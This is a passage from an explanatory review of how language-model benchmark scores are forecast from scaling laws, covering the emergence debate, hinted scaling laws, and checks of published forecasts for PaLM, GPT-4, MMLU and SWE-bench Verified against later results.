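| Small | 0.02 | 0.01, 0.01, 0.01 | 3.91 | 40% | 0.48 | 1 |
| Medium | 0.04 | 0.05, 0.005, 0.005 | 3.22 | 40% | 0.62 | 0 |
| Large | 0.08 | 0.06, 0.01, 0.01 | 2.53 | 50% | 0.40 | 1 |

The probability of the correct answer doubles from each model to the next, so the loss falls by the same amount each time. Accuracy drops to 0 and then recovers, because the medium model assigns slightly more probability to one wrong answer than to the correct one. Nobody could have predicted these changes in accuracy from the loss, which depends only on the probability of the correct answer.

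Schaeffer and colleagues looked for this effect in five model families and twelve multiple-choice benchmarks. For each question, they calculated the correlation between models' scores and their training compute. On ARC-Challenge, a science test, the correlation exceeded 0.75 for about 90% of questions when the score was the logarithm of the correct answer's probability. It exceeded 0.75 for only 40% after they rescaled the probabilities so that the listed choices summed to 1. Switching to the Brier score made little difference, but using accuracy weakened the correlations further. The other benchmarks showed similar patterns.

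Averaging over many questions doesn't reliably remove the problem. When probability moves from one wrong answer to another, the effect on accuracy depends on whether either was close to overtaking the correct one, so the changes may not cancel out. A forecaster would have to predict the probability of every wrong answer to every question. Those probabilities tend to rise with the correct answer's probability, but they vary by several orders of magnitude for any given value of it. But the correlations are for single questions, so they don't show how large the error would be in a forecast for a whole benchmark.

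### The dispute over emergence

Some benchmark scores stay near zero across several model sizes and then rise sharply in larger models. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. They concluded that extrapolating the performance of smaller models cannot predict such abilities.

In 2023, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied that many of these jumps come from the scoring rule. Suppose a model must produce ten tokens in a row to get a sum right, and gets each one right with probability $p$, so its chance of a correct answer is $p^{10}$. If $p$ rises steadily with model size from 0.5 to 0.7 to 0.9, that chance goes from 0.1% to 2.8% to 35%. On a test of 100 such sums, the smallest model would most likely score zero, which would give no sign of the later improvement. According to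 *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025), the three researchers found mostly smooth improvement when they replotted results with continuous measures, though they accepted that some real discontinuities could exist.

*Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024), by Du, Zeng and colleagues, disputes this. They argue that the probability of the correct option is the wrong measure for a multiple-choice question, since it can rise without the model getting better at telling correct options from incorrect ones. They make a similar objection to the Brier score, giving an example of two models that have learned nothing about the questions but score 1.5 and 0.75. A model that always puts all its probability on the first of four options would average 1.5, while one that gives each option 25% would score 0.75, halving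 the error only because it is less confident.

Du and colleagues propose that an ability appears when a model's pretraining loss falls below a task-specific threshold. They write that "continuous metrics cannot eliminate the observed tipping point" (quoted in *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?*, 2025). A survey, *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), also criticises the metric explanation and lists tasks where it finds that jumps remain, including modular arithmetic and translation into the phonetic alphabet.

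*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review, concludes that the choice of metric explains some reported cases of emergence, but that in others researchers have seen sharp transitions in continuous measures and in a model's internal representations during a single training run. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) recommends testing a claim of emergence by changing the metric, the prompts and the difficulty of the questions, and by looking for changes inside the model that come before the visible jump.

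Both sides agree that the benchmark scores jumped, but they disagree about whether a forecaster with better measurements could have predicted the jump. If the scoring rule caused it, a forecaster could have extrapolated $p$ and converted the result into a score. If the ability appears only below a certain loss, models above that loss may show no trend to extrapolate in any metric. Someone who in 2020 expected flat scores to stay flat made an avoidable mistake in the first case and an understandable one in the second.

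### Averages and single tasks

Gadre, Smyrnis and colleagues (2024), in *Language models scale reliably with over-training and on downstream tasks*, ran an early controlled test of the two-step method. They trained 104 models, with up to 6.9 billion parameters, on three collections of text. In place of an S-curve, they used

$$\text{error rate} = \epsilon - k\,e^{-\gamma L}$$

where $L$ is the loss and the other letters are fitted constants. The error rate starts near $\epsilon$ and falls faster as the loss goes down. They then forecast the 6.9-billion-parameter models from small models that had together used a twentieth of the compute.

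Forecasts of the average error rate over 17 tasks were off by 0.05%, 0.14% and 2.94% of the true rate, depending on the training text. Single tasks were far less predictable. On HellaSwag, a test of choosing the right continuation for a passage, the forecasts were off by 26%, 80% and 82%. If the true error rate were 30%, a forecast off by 80% would miss it by 24 percentage points.

The accuracy of the forecast average also depended heavily on one model. When Gadre and colleagues left the 1.4-billion-parameter model out of the fit, the error rose from 0.05% to 10.64%. Training that model had taken about nine-tenths of the compute behind the forecast. Their loss forecasts didn't use it, and still came within 0.7% of the actual loss with a three-hundredth of the compute used to train the target model.

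Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, reexamined the data for all 46 tasks that Gadre and colleagues had tested. Scores closely followed a straight line on only 18 of them (39%) after a simple transformation of the loss. On the other 28, scores fell as models improved, rose and then fell, showed no trend, were very noisy or jumped suddenly.

Lourie and colleagues also found that small changes in set-up could reverse a conclusion. Models trained on one collection of web text seemed to improve faster on a conversation test than models trained on another, but the order flipped when the researchers measured loss on code instead of web text. They then compared two research groups' results on ten tasks that both had used, and the trends differed on three. Scores on CommonsenseQA rose and fell in one group's results but followed a clean curve in the other's.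 The groups' set-ups differed in details such as the number of answer choices. On BoolQ, a yes-or-no test, one group's models covered too narrow a range of loss to reveal any trend.

### Predicting scores directly

Each step of the two-step method adds its own error. Krajewski and colleagues avoid the intermediate loss by fitting

$$-\ln Q = \frac{A}{C^{\alpha}}$$

where $Q$ is the accuracy and $C$ the training compute. On multiple-choice tests they first subtract the score expected from guessing. If $Q$ is 20% at some level of compute and $\alpha$ is 0.3, three successive tenfold increases in compute raise it to 45%, 67% and 82%. The formula produces an S-shape with only two fitted constants.

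The direct formula was tested on models with up to 17 billion parameters, all trained with the same recipe. It was fitted to runs with up to $6 \times 10^{21}$ FLOP, then used to predict the scores of runs with up to 6.7 times as much compute. The average error over twelve benchmarks was 2.0 points, ranging from 0.5 on a science quiz to 5.6 on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. In a separate comparison, the formula's average error was 1.5 points, compared with 4.4 and 4.7 for two versions of the two-step method.

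Krajewski and colleagues fitted the formula only to runs that scored at least 5 points above chance. This made the fit more stable, but it also means the method can't forecast a benchmark on which all the small models still score near chance. When the researchers trained models on C4, a different collection of web text, the scores on mathematics and code stayed at chance.

Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025), in *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models*, tested how far such a forecast can reach. They used Pythia, a family of open models spanning about five orders of magnitude in compute. Each model attempted 128 problems from GSM8K and 128 competition problems from another set. The models wrote out their answers, so the correct answer did not have to compete with listed wrong ones. They measured the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts succeeds, and fitted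 a power law with an irreducible term to the negative logarithm of that chance.

One study backtested a scaling law on the model trained with the most compute. On GSM8K, the forecasts were useful when the largest fitted model had at least about a hundredth of the target's compute. The error then settled at around 10% of the negative logarithm of the pass rate, whether the model had one attempt or a hundred. With an error of that size, a true pass rate of 2% would be forecast as 1.4% or 3.0%. When the gap in compute was larger, the errors grew and the fitted constants became unstable.

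A second law replaced compute with the probability that a model gives to worked reference solutions. Its constants stayed stable over about five orders of magnitude, but its predictions were no more accurate overall. Using it to forecast the score of a model that hasn't been trained yet would also require forecasting that probability first.

*Neural Neural Scaling Laws* replaces the formula with a small neural network. The network takes a model's scores from the first 20% of its training run, along with the probabilities the model gives to individual tokens, and predicts its scores for the rest of the run. Across 66 tasks, the average error was 1.99 points, compared with 3.56 for an S-curve fitted to each task. The researchers gave the S-curves the true future loss, so the 3.56-point error came entirely from converting loss into scores. On model families other than those used for fitting,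 the S-curves' errors were about four times as large as on new runs of the same kind.

A version of the network given no information about loss still beat the S-curves on nine of the ten main benchmarks. A model's early scores thus seem to predict its later scores better than even perfect knowledge of its average loss does. This helps a developer who has completed a fifth of the run, but not one who is deciding whether to start it.

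### Giving small models hints

None of these methods can forecast a benchmark from small models that all score near zero on it. van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues (2026), in *Hinted Scaling Laws*, deal with the floor by making the benchmark easier in small steps. At hint level $H = 0$ the model takes the original test, and its score rises as $H$ increases. They tried three kinds of hint:

- Truncation shows the model the first part of a worked solution, reworded so that it doesn't give away the final answer.
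- Masking shows the whole solution with some of the words hidden at random.
- Logit mixing lets a stronger model, the teacher, influence each token that the small model writes.

They tested the hints on the Delphi ladder with GSM8K. Without hints, the models stay at the floor until about $10^{22}$ FLOP. With half the words of the solution visible, every model from $9 \times 10^{18}$ FLOP upwards scored above 7%. Scores rose smoothly with the hint level, and larger models generally stayed ahead of smaller ones. A hint therefore acts much like extra compute, which the researchers express in a joint law:

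$$\text{score} = \max\Big(F,\; l + (u-l)\,\sigma\big(p\log_{10} C + qH + r\big)\Big)$$

$F$ is the floor, $l$ and $u$ are the lower and upper limits of the S-curve, and $p$, $q$ and $r$ are fitted constants. If $p$ were 2 and $q$ were 6, a hint of $H = 0.5$ would raise the score as much as a 30-fold increase in compute. So the scores of small models with hints show the part of the curve that larger models will reach without hints. To forecast a larger model's score on the original test, the researchers enter its compute and set $H$ to zero.

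The best results came from logit mixing. The teacher was Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, with the worked solution in its prompt. The joint law, fitted to Delphi models trained with at most $10^{20}$ FLOP, predicted the GSM8K score of the $10^{23}$ FLOP model to within 3 points of the actual 25.9%. An ordinary S-curve fitted to the same models' unhinted scores was 13 points too low, and adding models with up to $10^{22}$ FLOP only reduced the error to 12 points. When the researchers fitted the ordinary curve to the three smallest models alone, its prediction was too high, as one would expect if scores near the floor barely constrain the curve.

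Repeating the forecast with nine different sets of small models gave an average error of 3.3 points and a maximum of 6.6. But these results depended on training most of the small models three times with different random seeds and averaging the scores. With only the original run at each compute budget, the average error was 10.2 points.

Truncation and masking don't require a teacher. On Delphi, one method's forecasts were too high and the other's too low, but their average was fairly accurate. The researchers also used this average on families of finished chat models and two much harder tests, AIME (competition mathematics) and Humanity's Last Exam. Working from two small Qwen2.5 models, the ordinary S-curve predicted nearly 100% on AIME for a larger model that scored 12%, while the forecast using hints was off by 3 points. Across all the families, hints cut the median error from 21 points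 to 4.3.

These comparisons somewhat favour hints. The main results leave out cases in which every model in a family scored above zero on the original test, where an ordinary curve has more usable data to fit. All the forecasts are backtests. The Delphi team had also found another way to handle scores stuck at the floor, by fitting the step from loss to score on models from outside the ladder, and this method is harder to beat than the ordinary S-curve.

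Hints are also hardest to use for the forecasts that matter most, which are those of abilities no existing model has. Hints require worked solutions, and logit mixing also requires a teacher that is already better at the task than the small models. For a new ability, there might be no such teacher. For the chat models, the researchers used the largest model in each fitted set as the teacher, with the solution in its prompt, and the forecasts were poor.

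### Reading the results together

The studies seem to reach opposite conclusions, but they tested different things.

| Study | Scores | Furthest forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gadre and colleagues | Average of 17 tasks | 20 times the compute | Off by 0.05% to 2.9% of the error rate |
| Lourie and colleagues | 46 single tasks | None (quality of fit only) | Close fit on 39% |
| Krajewski and colleagues | 12 benchmarks, runs above chance | 6.7 times | 2.0 points |
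| Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) | GSM8K pass rates | About 100 times | About 10% of the negative logarithm |
| *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* | 66 tasks, run already under way | 5 times | 2.0 points |
| van Adrichem and colleagues | GSM8K with hints | 1,000 times | Within 3 points |

Gadre and colleagues and Lourie and colleagues used the same models, so their results differ mostly because of averaging and task selection. Gadre and colleagues averaged 17 tasks on which a small model had already beaten chance by 10 points, while the 46 tasks that Lourie and colleagues examined include many on which no small model had. An average can also follow a smooth curve when most of the individual tasks don't. Lourie and colleagues counted a sudden S-shaped rise as irregular because it doesn't fit a straight line, whereas the formula that Krajewski and colleagues used can fit such a rise once it has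 begun. Krajewski and colleagues also kept the training recipe fixed and predicted less than one order of magnitude ahead.

Someone judging an old forecast of a benchmark score should find out how the small models behind it scored. If they all did no better than guessing, their scores were consistent with almost any prediction, and a correct forecast deserves little credit unless it had some other basis. The forecast should also be judged only on what it predicted. A forecast of an average over many tasks hasn't failed because a model did badly on one of them, and its success doesn't show that the forecaster could have predicted the score on any single task.

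Converting an error in the predicted score back into loss also helps. In the steep part of the made-up S-curve, a 10-point error in the score corresponds to an error of only about 1% in loss, which is weak evidence against the scaling law. If the developer has published the model's loss on the same text, the judge can enter it in the forecaster's S-curve, and any remaining error comes from converting loss to score.

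## How did published benchmark forecasts fare once later models arrived?

Several researchers have published forecasts of benchmark scores for models that did not yet exist but have since been released. Most of the forecasts were fairly close, at least on average. But nearly every comparison required estimating a missing number, usually the later model's training compute, and a different estimate can change how accurate the forecast appears.

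### Finnveden's curves and the PaLM check

Finnveden (2020), in *Extrapolating GPT-N performance*, took the benchmark scores of the eight models in the GPT-3 paper and extended them to models far larger than GPT-3. OpenAI had trained all eight on 300 billion tokens, which was much more text than the small ones needed. Plotting scores against model size would therefore have flattered the small models and understated the benefit of scale. Finnveden used loss on the horizontal axis instead, and proceeded in four steps:

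1. Rescale each score so that 0 is what guessing would get and 1 is the highest score possible.
2. Sort the benchmarks into 11 categories and give each category equal weight in the average.
3. Fit a straight line and an S-curve to the rescaled scores, plotted against the logarithm of the loss.
4. Convert loss into parameters, tokens and compute with the law of Kaplan and colleagues that relates loss to model size and data.

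The first two steps involved some guesswork. Where the GPT-3 paper gave a human score, Finnveden set the maximum about 5% above it. For translation he found no good data and picked a maximum of 55 on BLEU, a measure of how closely a translation matches a human one. Giving each category equal weight also affected the overall trend. Arithmetic had ten benchmarks, against an average of about 4.5 per category, and its scores rose sharply in the largest model, so weighting every benchmark equally would have made the trend appear to accelerate at the end.

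Finnveden concluded that near-maximum scores would require at least three orders of magnitude more compute than GPT-3, costing around $1 billion in 2020 prices. He would have been somewhat surprised if two orders of magnitude had been enough, and thought five or six more likely than not to be enough. He treated the S-curves as his median guess, but suspected they were more likely to be too low than too high. His forecasts were conditional and had no dates. They also assumed GPT-3's methods, although he noted that better methods might save one or two orders of magnitude within five years.

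Google's PaLM allowed the first check of the forecasts in April 2022. It had 540 billion parameters and was trained on 780 billion tokens, using about eight times GPT-3's compute. Google had not reported a comparable loss, so in *PaLM in "Extrapolating GPT-N performance"* (2022) Finnveden inferred PaLM's position on the loss axis from its size and data. He did not refit the curves, which were based only on the GPT-3 models.

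PaLM scored above the curve on SuperGLUE, a collection of language-understanding tests, and on the curve for common-sense reasoning and reading comprehension. It fell below the curve on factual questions, on completing passages and on Winograd problems, in which the model must work out what a pronoun refers to. The average was right on trend, though Finnveden attached little importance to that because the weights used to calculate it were arbitrary.

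He also pointed out that "on trend" was a slightly disappointing result, because PaLM came two years after GPT-3 and its developers claimed to have improved the method. If those improvements had only doubled the value of each operation, PaLM, which used eight times GPT-3's compute, should have scored like a GPT-3-style model with 16 times GPT-3's compute, so scoring like one with eight times would be a shortfall.

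### A new axis for PaLM-2 and GPT-4

By May 2023, when Finnveden added PaLM-2 and GPT-4, the Chinchilla results had superseded the scaling law he had used for his horizontal axis. He therefore redrew the axis to show reducible loss calculated with the Chinchilla formula.

The formula gives PaLM a reducible loss of 0.234, with 0.042 from its model size and 0.192 from its amount of training data. A model that split compute optimally between size and data would reach the same loss with about $7 \times 10^{23}$ FLOP, less than a third of the $2.5 \times 10^{24}$ that PaLM used. Plotting PaLM at this lower compute moves it to the left, so the same scores imply faster progress for anyone who splits compute well.

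For the GPT-3 models, Finnveden took each model's reported loss, used the older law to find the smallest combination of size and data that should reach it, and put that combination into the Chinchilla formula. He thought using the true sizes and token counts instead would overrate the small models, whose training settings probably kept them from making full use of so much text. The two methods differ by a factor of about 1.6 in compute for GPT-3 itself and about four for the smallest models, which changes the slope of any curve drawn through them.

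He fitted the new curves to PaLM as well as the GPT-3 models. GPT-4 therefore tested a forecast revised in 2023 and is weaker evidence about the one published in 2020.

Whether PaLM-2 beat the trend depends on the compute estimate. Google had not published the model's size, so Finnveden relied on a press leak of 340 billion parameters and 3.6 trillion tokens. He thought PaLM-2 could be equivalent to a well-balanced model with anything from $3.9 \times 10^{24}$ to $1.4 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP. Its average score was slightly above the trend at the low end of that range and slightly below it at the high end. On a hypothetical benchmark where the logit of the score rises by 1 with every tenfold increase in compute, a curve that predicts 80% at the low estimate predicts 87% at the high one. A model that scores 84% would be above the first prediction and below the second.

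For GPT-4 he used an outside estimate of $2 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, and assumed that OpenAI had split the compute well. OpenAI had reported scores on only four of the more than 20 benchmarks in his data:

| Benchmark | What it tests | GPT-4 against the curve |
|---|---|---|
| ARC | School science questions | Above |
| HellaSwag | Choosing how a passage continues | On |
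| WinoGrande | What a pronoun refers to | Below |
| DROP | Reading with some arithmetic | Below |

The average was again on trend, or perhaps a little under, since Finnveden had expected better algorithms and fine-tuning to lift GPT-4 above the level predicted from compute alone. The same four scores would have compared better with the curve if the compute estimate had been a quarter as large, roughly what another forecaster had assumed a few months earlier.

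Four benchmarks are also a small sample, and OpenAI chose them. Two were easy to forecast because they were nearly saturated. GPT-4 scored 96.3% on ARC and 95.3% on HellaSwag, according to data collected in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024).

Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4 used about 60 times as much training compute as GPT-3. GPT-4 came close to the maximum score on those two benchmarks with a much smaller increase in compute than the factor of 1,000 estimated in the 2020 post. But the post's estimate was for the average of all the categories, and GPT-4's published scores cover too few of them to test it.

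### GPT-4's exam score, forecast a month ahead

In *GPT-4 Predictions* (2023), an independent forecaster tried to predict GPT-4 that February, a month before its release. The forecast is useful because it shows every step from hardware to benchmark score.

The author assumed that OpenAI had used between 2,000 and 15,000 of Nvidia's A100 chips for one to six months. This gave a median of $5.6 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP, with half of the probability between $3.2 \times 10^{24}$ and $9.7 \times 10^{24}$. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had said that GPT-4 wouldn't be much bigger than GPT-3, so the author chose 175 billion parameters and 4 trillion tokens. From these, the author calculated a loss of 1.87 with the Chinchilla formula, then converted the loss into a score on the MMLU exam using a straight line fitted to five earlier models.

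The author's own *Retrospective on 'GPT-4 Predictions' After the Release of GPT-4* (2023) compares these predictions with what was known after the release:

| Quantity | Forecast | Later figure |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | $5.6 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP | $2.2 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP (outside estimate) |
| MMLU score | 79.4% | 86.4% |
| Longest input | 8,192 tokens | 8,192 or 32,768, depending on the version |
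| Type of input | Text | Text and images |

The surviving copy of the February post gives 78.9% for MMLU, and a line fitted to its five data points gives the same number. The half-point difference is harmless, but an archived copy of the original would settle it.

The retrospective puts the error on MMLU at 8.1% and calls the forecast fairly accurate. A reader replied that the author had predicted 20.6% wrong answers when GPT-4 gave 13.6%, so the forecast was about 50% too high. Both calculations are right. The best MMLU score before GPT-4 was 75.2%, from a fine-tuned version of PaLM. Predicting no improvement on that score would have been off by 11.2 points, while the forecast was off by 7.0. The forecast's error was therefore about 40% smaller, which is a skill score of about 0.4.

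A 7-point miss is also no larger than the scatter in the data used to draw the line. GPT-3 and Gopher had almost the same calculated loss (2.00 and 1.99) but scored 43.9% and 60.0%. The line misses GPT-3's score by nearly 9 points, even though GPT-3 was part of that data.

With the later compute estimate and the best split between model size and data, the same formula and line predict 88%, less than 2 points from the result, so the low compute estimate seems to be the main cause of the miss. But the line can't stay accurate as loss keeps falling. It reaches 100% at a loss of 1.77, above the formula's irreducible loss of 1.69, and predicts scores above 100% at lower losses.

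The author also claims some success in predicting GPT-4's loss, but this claim is weaker. OpenAI published a loss only on its own code, which isn't comparable, so the author used the same five models to infer a loss of 1.85 from GPT-4's MMLU score. This cannot independently confirm the loss forecast, because that forecast was used to predict the MMLU score.

### Owen's backtest on BIG-Bench and MMLU

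In Epoch AI's *How predictable is language model benchmark performance?* (2023), David Owen tried to measure how accurate benchmark forecasts usually are. He collected results for 36 models of 11 architectures, spanning five orders of magnitude of compute, on MMLU and on BIG-Bench, a large collection of varied tasks.

Owen gave each model a scaled compute, which is the compute a well-balanced model would need to reach the same loss under the scaling law. This is the same correction that puts PaLM at $7 \times 10^{23}$ FLOP. He then fitted an S-curve to the weaker models and measured its error on the stronger ones.

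The curves for whole benchmarks were off by an average of 6 percentage points when predicting one order of magnitude ahead. Errors grew as the forecasts reached further ahead, and forecasts worked poorly when the fitted models had barely begun to improve. On single tasks, more than half of the forecasts had an error below 10%, but a minority were far worse, especially on multiple-choice tasks. The single-task forecasts still beat both chance and the per-task average, which is a much harder baseline.

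Owen could see the general shape of the results when he chose the S-curve, as in any backtest. But he used only simple curves with few constants, which limited how much he could tune them to fit those results.

Owen also forecast that, if the trend continued, BIG-Bench scores would pass 80%, which he took as human level, at a scaled compute of around $6 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP. He gave about a 90% chance that they would do so by $5 \times 10^{26}$ FLOP. Checking this forecast requires a model's parameter and token counts as well as its BIG-Bench score. Developers of leading models mostly stopped publishing those counts, so a score above 80% from one of these models shows that the level is attainable but not whether the compute estimate was right.

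### Ruan and colleagues' preregistered curves

Ruan and colleagues avoided the problem of unknown compute by predicting difficult scores from easier ones. They started with 77 open models from 21 families and their scores on standard benchmarks such as MMLU and HellaSwag. Models that do well on one of these tend to do well on the rest, so three numbers per model were enough to capture about 97% of the variation. The first number, which is close to a general average, captured nearly 80% by itself. The researchers then fitted S-curves from the three numbers to scores on harder tasks:

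$$\text{error} = h \cdot \sigma(\beta_1 S_1 + \beta_2 S_2 + \beta_3 S_3 + \alpha)$$

$S_1$ to $S_3$ are the model's three numbers, and the other letters are fitted constants. To test the curves, the researchers usually fitted them to 47 models trained with no more compute than Llama-2-7B, a small open model from Meta, and then predicted the results of 30 stronger models. The tasks included several that Wei and colleagues had called emergent, such as unscrambling words. The curves predicted results on these tasks much better than training compute did, probably because different model families get very different results from the same compute.

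In May 2024 the researchers published their fitted formulas and promised to test them on new models four months later. By 1 September they had collected 20 new models from eight families, including Llama-3.1-405B, one of the most capable open models at the time. They report that the curves for the four main emergent tasks extrapolated accurately to the new models. For GSM8K, a test of school mathematics, they had registered separate curves for different ways of prompting. The curve for prompts that didn't ask the model to reason step by step was "a bit off", but it still followed the general trend and predicted performance more accurately than a curve based on compute.

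This is the cleanest test among the published benchmark forecasts because the formulas were public before the models appeared. But the researchers scored their own work and had not said how large an error would count as failure. They also added three harder benchmarks to the update, choosing ones on which some open models already scored well above the floor. The results on those three benchmarks are backtests because they came from new fits.

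A good result here also supports a narrower claim than a good result for Finnveden would. To use these curves, a forecaster needs the new model's scores on the easy benchmarks. The forecaster can then predict how the model will probably do on word scrambles, but not how much compute it takes to build such a model or when anyone will build one.

The same paper has less evidence for its claim about agents, which are models that carry out tasks in many steps. The researchers held out the top 10% of models on two agent benchmarks and predicted their scores from those of weaker models. The held-out models were GPT-4 and Claude 2 on one benchmark and only GPT-4 on the other. All of these scores already existed when the researchers made the predictions.

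### SWE-bench Verified in January 2026

In *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (2025), Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues forecast how well AI agents would perform by a specific date. Their main benchmark was SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real problems from open-source Python projects. An agent solves a problem if its code change passes a hidden set of tests.

The researchers first compared six forecasting methods on 38 models and six ordinary benchmarks. Each method uses either training compute or release date as its input. Some predict the benchmark score directly with an S-curve. The others first predict a general measure of ability, either PC-1, a single number that summarises a model's scores on many benchmarks, or Elo, a rating based on which of two models' answers people prefer. The researchers sorted the models by date into four groups, fitted each method to the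 earlier groups and predicted the next. The errors below are root-mean-square errors in percentage points, for models that set a new record.

| Intermediate step | Starting from compute | Starting from release date |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11.9 | 12.5 |
| Elo | 19.7 | 9.5 |
| PC-1 | 10.5 | 8.2 |

Release date predicted performance better than compute whenever there was an intermediate step. That makes sense for record-setting models, because the date reflects better algorithms as well as growing compute. But some test periods lasted only two months, and few models set records, so small differences in the table mean little. The researchers chose the second-best method, which uses release date and Elo, because both are public for nearly all leading models. Their forecast for 2026 therefore extends a trend over time and doesn't test a law relating compute to performance.

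An agent's score also depends on its scaffold, the program that gives the model tools, runs its commands and decides when to stop. Pimpale and colleagues wrote a simple scaffold with two command shells, a file editor, a limit of 50 messages and no repeated attempts. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved about 33% of the problems with this scaffold and 62.2% with the best public scaffold for that model. They therefore made two forecasts for January 2026, a low-elicitation forecast of 54% for agents with a simple scaffold and a high-elicitation forecast of 87% for the best reported agents. These figures are from the paper's abstract; its introduction has 55% and 85%.

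The high forecast is easy to compare with a result because it was fitted to the highest publicly reported scores, whoever reported them. *SWE-bench Verified*, a list of published results from There's AI For That, shows Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 at 80.9% on 24 November 2025. *Claude 4.5 Benchmarks on Hugging Face and Industry Coding Standards* (2025), an overview from late December, still lists this as the record, ahead of GPT-5.1 at 76.3%. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 80.8% in early February. The best published score around January was therefore about 81%, so the forecast was 6 points too high, or 4 points using the introduction's figure.

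The low forecast is better compared with scores from mini-SWE-agent, a simple command-line scaffold, than with the score Anthropic reported, because a developer can tune the set-up to its own model. The benchmark's maintainers use mini-SWE-agent to compare models on equal terms, and Willison (2026), in *SWE-bench February 2026 leaderboard update*, welcomes their results as a rare set that the laboratories didn't report themselves. Wizwand's *Software Engineering on SWE-Bench Verified (SWE-Agent Metrics)* lists Opus 4.5 at 77.8% with this scaffold, and its *Software Engineering on SWE-Bench Verified (Score)* lists another run at 76.2%. These runs date from February and April 2026, but the model had been available since November 2025.

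| Forecast for January 2026 | Predicted | Closest result | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple scaffold | 54% | 76% to 78% | 22 to 24 points too low |
| Best reported agent | 87% | 81% | 6 points too high |

The later runs don't exactly match the simple scaffold in the low forecast. They may have allowed more than 50 messages, and newer models can spend much more computation on reasoning before they act, which the forecast explicitly excluded. A strict test would run Opus 4.5 in the original scaffold with its original limits, but those conditions would have to lower the model's score by more than 20 points for the forecast to hold. Even Claude Sonnet 4.5, the weakest model using mini-SWE-agent among the leading entries on Wizwand's list, scored 68.4%.

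Pimpale and colleagues' largest error was in the gap between simple and elaborate scaffolds. They forecast 33 points for January 2026, but the gap for Opus 4.5 was between 3 and 5. This is probably because developers had begun training models to use tools and correct their own mistakes, which left less for a good scaffold to add. The gap is not this small for every model. On a related and harder test, the Center for AI Safety's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* found that GPT models scored between 4 and 25 points higher with OpenAI's own coding agent than with a plain command line. Claude Opus 4.6 scored slightly higher with the plain command line than in Anthropic's own report.

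The researchers also predicted that the best agents would reach 90% around March 2026, with a 95% interval from October 2025 to September 2027, and that agents with simple scaffolds would reach it in January 2028. By 1 September 2026, Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified* listed Claude Opus 5 at 97% with mini-SWE-agent, a simple scaffold. The forecast for the best agents was at most about six months off, and the one for simple scaffolds was at least 16 months too late.

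The verdict on the 87% forecast also depends on when it is judged. Top scores stayed around 81% from November to February, and a critic writing then could have said that the forecast had failed and the trend had ended. By mid-April, Claude Opus 4.7 had scored 87.6%, about three and a half months later than forecast. It is fair to judge the forecast by these scores because it was about results on SWE-bench Verified, whatever faults that benchmark may have as a test of programming.

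Some of the paper's other forecasts gave such wide ranges that they were unlikely to be wrong. For RE-Bench, which tests whether agents can do machine-learning research, the 95% interval for when agents would match human experts ran from August 2025 to May 2033. A result within that range of nearly eight years would be weak evidence for the method.

### What the cases have in common

The forecasts erred in both directions. On the logit scale, the forecast of GPT-4's MMLU score was 0.50 too low, and the forecast for the best SWE-bench agents was 0.46 too high. Neither error supports a general claim that people who extrapolate curves are too optimistic or too cautious. The forecast for simple scaffolds missed by 1.0 to 1.1, about twice as much, because it was based on the assumption that developers would keep building models that needed elaborate scaffolds.

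Forecasts of average scores were more accurate than forecasts of the individual results behind them, as in the tests by Gadre and colleagues. PaLM and GPT-4 were on trend overall, but their results on individual categories and benchmarks fell both above and below the curve. Owen found the same pattern with many more tasks.

All of these forecasts have also been tested only over short ranges. PaLM had 8 times as much compute as GPT-3, and GPT-4 had perhaps 60 times as much. Owen's 6-point error applies to a tenfold increase in compute, and the SWE-bench forecast covered 11 months. Finnveden's extrapolation over five or six orders of magnitude still extends far beyond the tested range.

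The forecasters did most of the scoring themselves. Finnveden's forecasts, *GPT-4 Predictions* and Ruan and colleagues' forecasts were all revisited by the people who made them, who deserve credit for reporting misses as well as hits. But people who revisit an old forecast in public are probably not typical of everyone who made one, so their success rate may not hold for benchmark forecasts in general.

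## Which benchmark should judge the forecast?

A scorer should use the benchmark the forecaster named, because anyone who picks a test after seeing the results can choose one that gives the verdict they want. However, benchmarks tend to saturate within one to three years, according to Epoch AI. Many forecasts look further ahead than that. By the time a forecast falls due, the benchmark's questions may also have leaked into training data, or its maintainers may have corrected or abandoned it. Most of these problems bias the verdict in a known direction, so a scorer who understands them can sometimes still use the result.

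### Saturation and faulty questions

A benchmark is saturated when the best models answer nearly every question correctly, so scores can barely rise even if the models keep improving. Saturation therefore favours forecasts of a slowdown over forecasts of large further gains. It matters less for a threshold forecast, such as "a model will score 90% by 2026", because checking it only requires knowing when a model first reached that score.

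Scores can also stall well short of 100% because some questions are broken. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that the best score on this set of 500 programming problems rose only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. To find out why, OpenAI had engineers review the 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. They found serious faults in 59.4% of them. In 35.5% of the reviewed problems, the hidden tests demanded one particular implementation. For example, one test rejected many working solutions because it required a function called `get_annotation`, a name that the problem description never mentions. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the description didn't ask for.

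That makes about 82 faulty problems, or 16% of the benchmark. If no model could solve them, the highest possible score would be about 84%. No agent could then have reached the 87% that Pimpale and colleagues forecast for January 2026, and a score of 81% would mean that a model had solved 97% of the sound problems. Such faults bias the verdict against forecasts of progress. Tests that accept wrong solutions would bias it the other way, but OpenAI was unlikely to find them because it reviewed only problems that a model had often failed.

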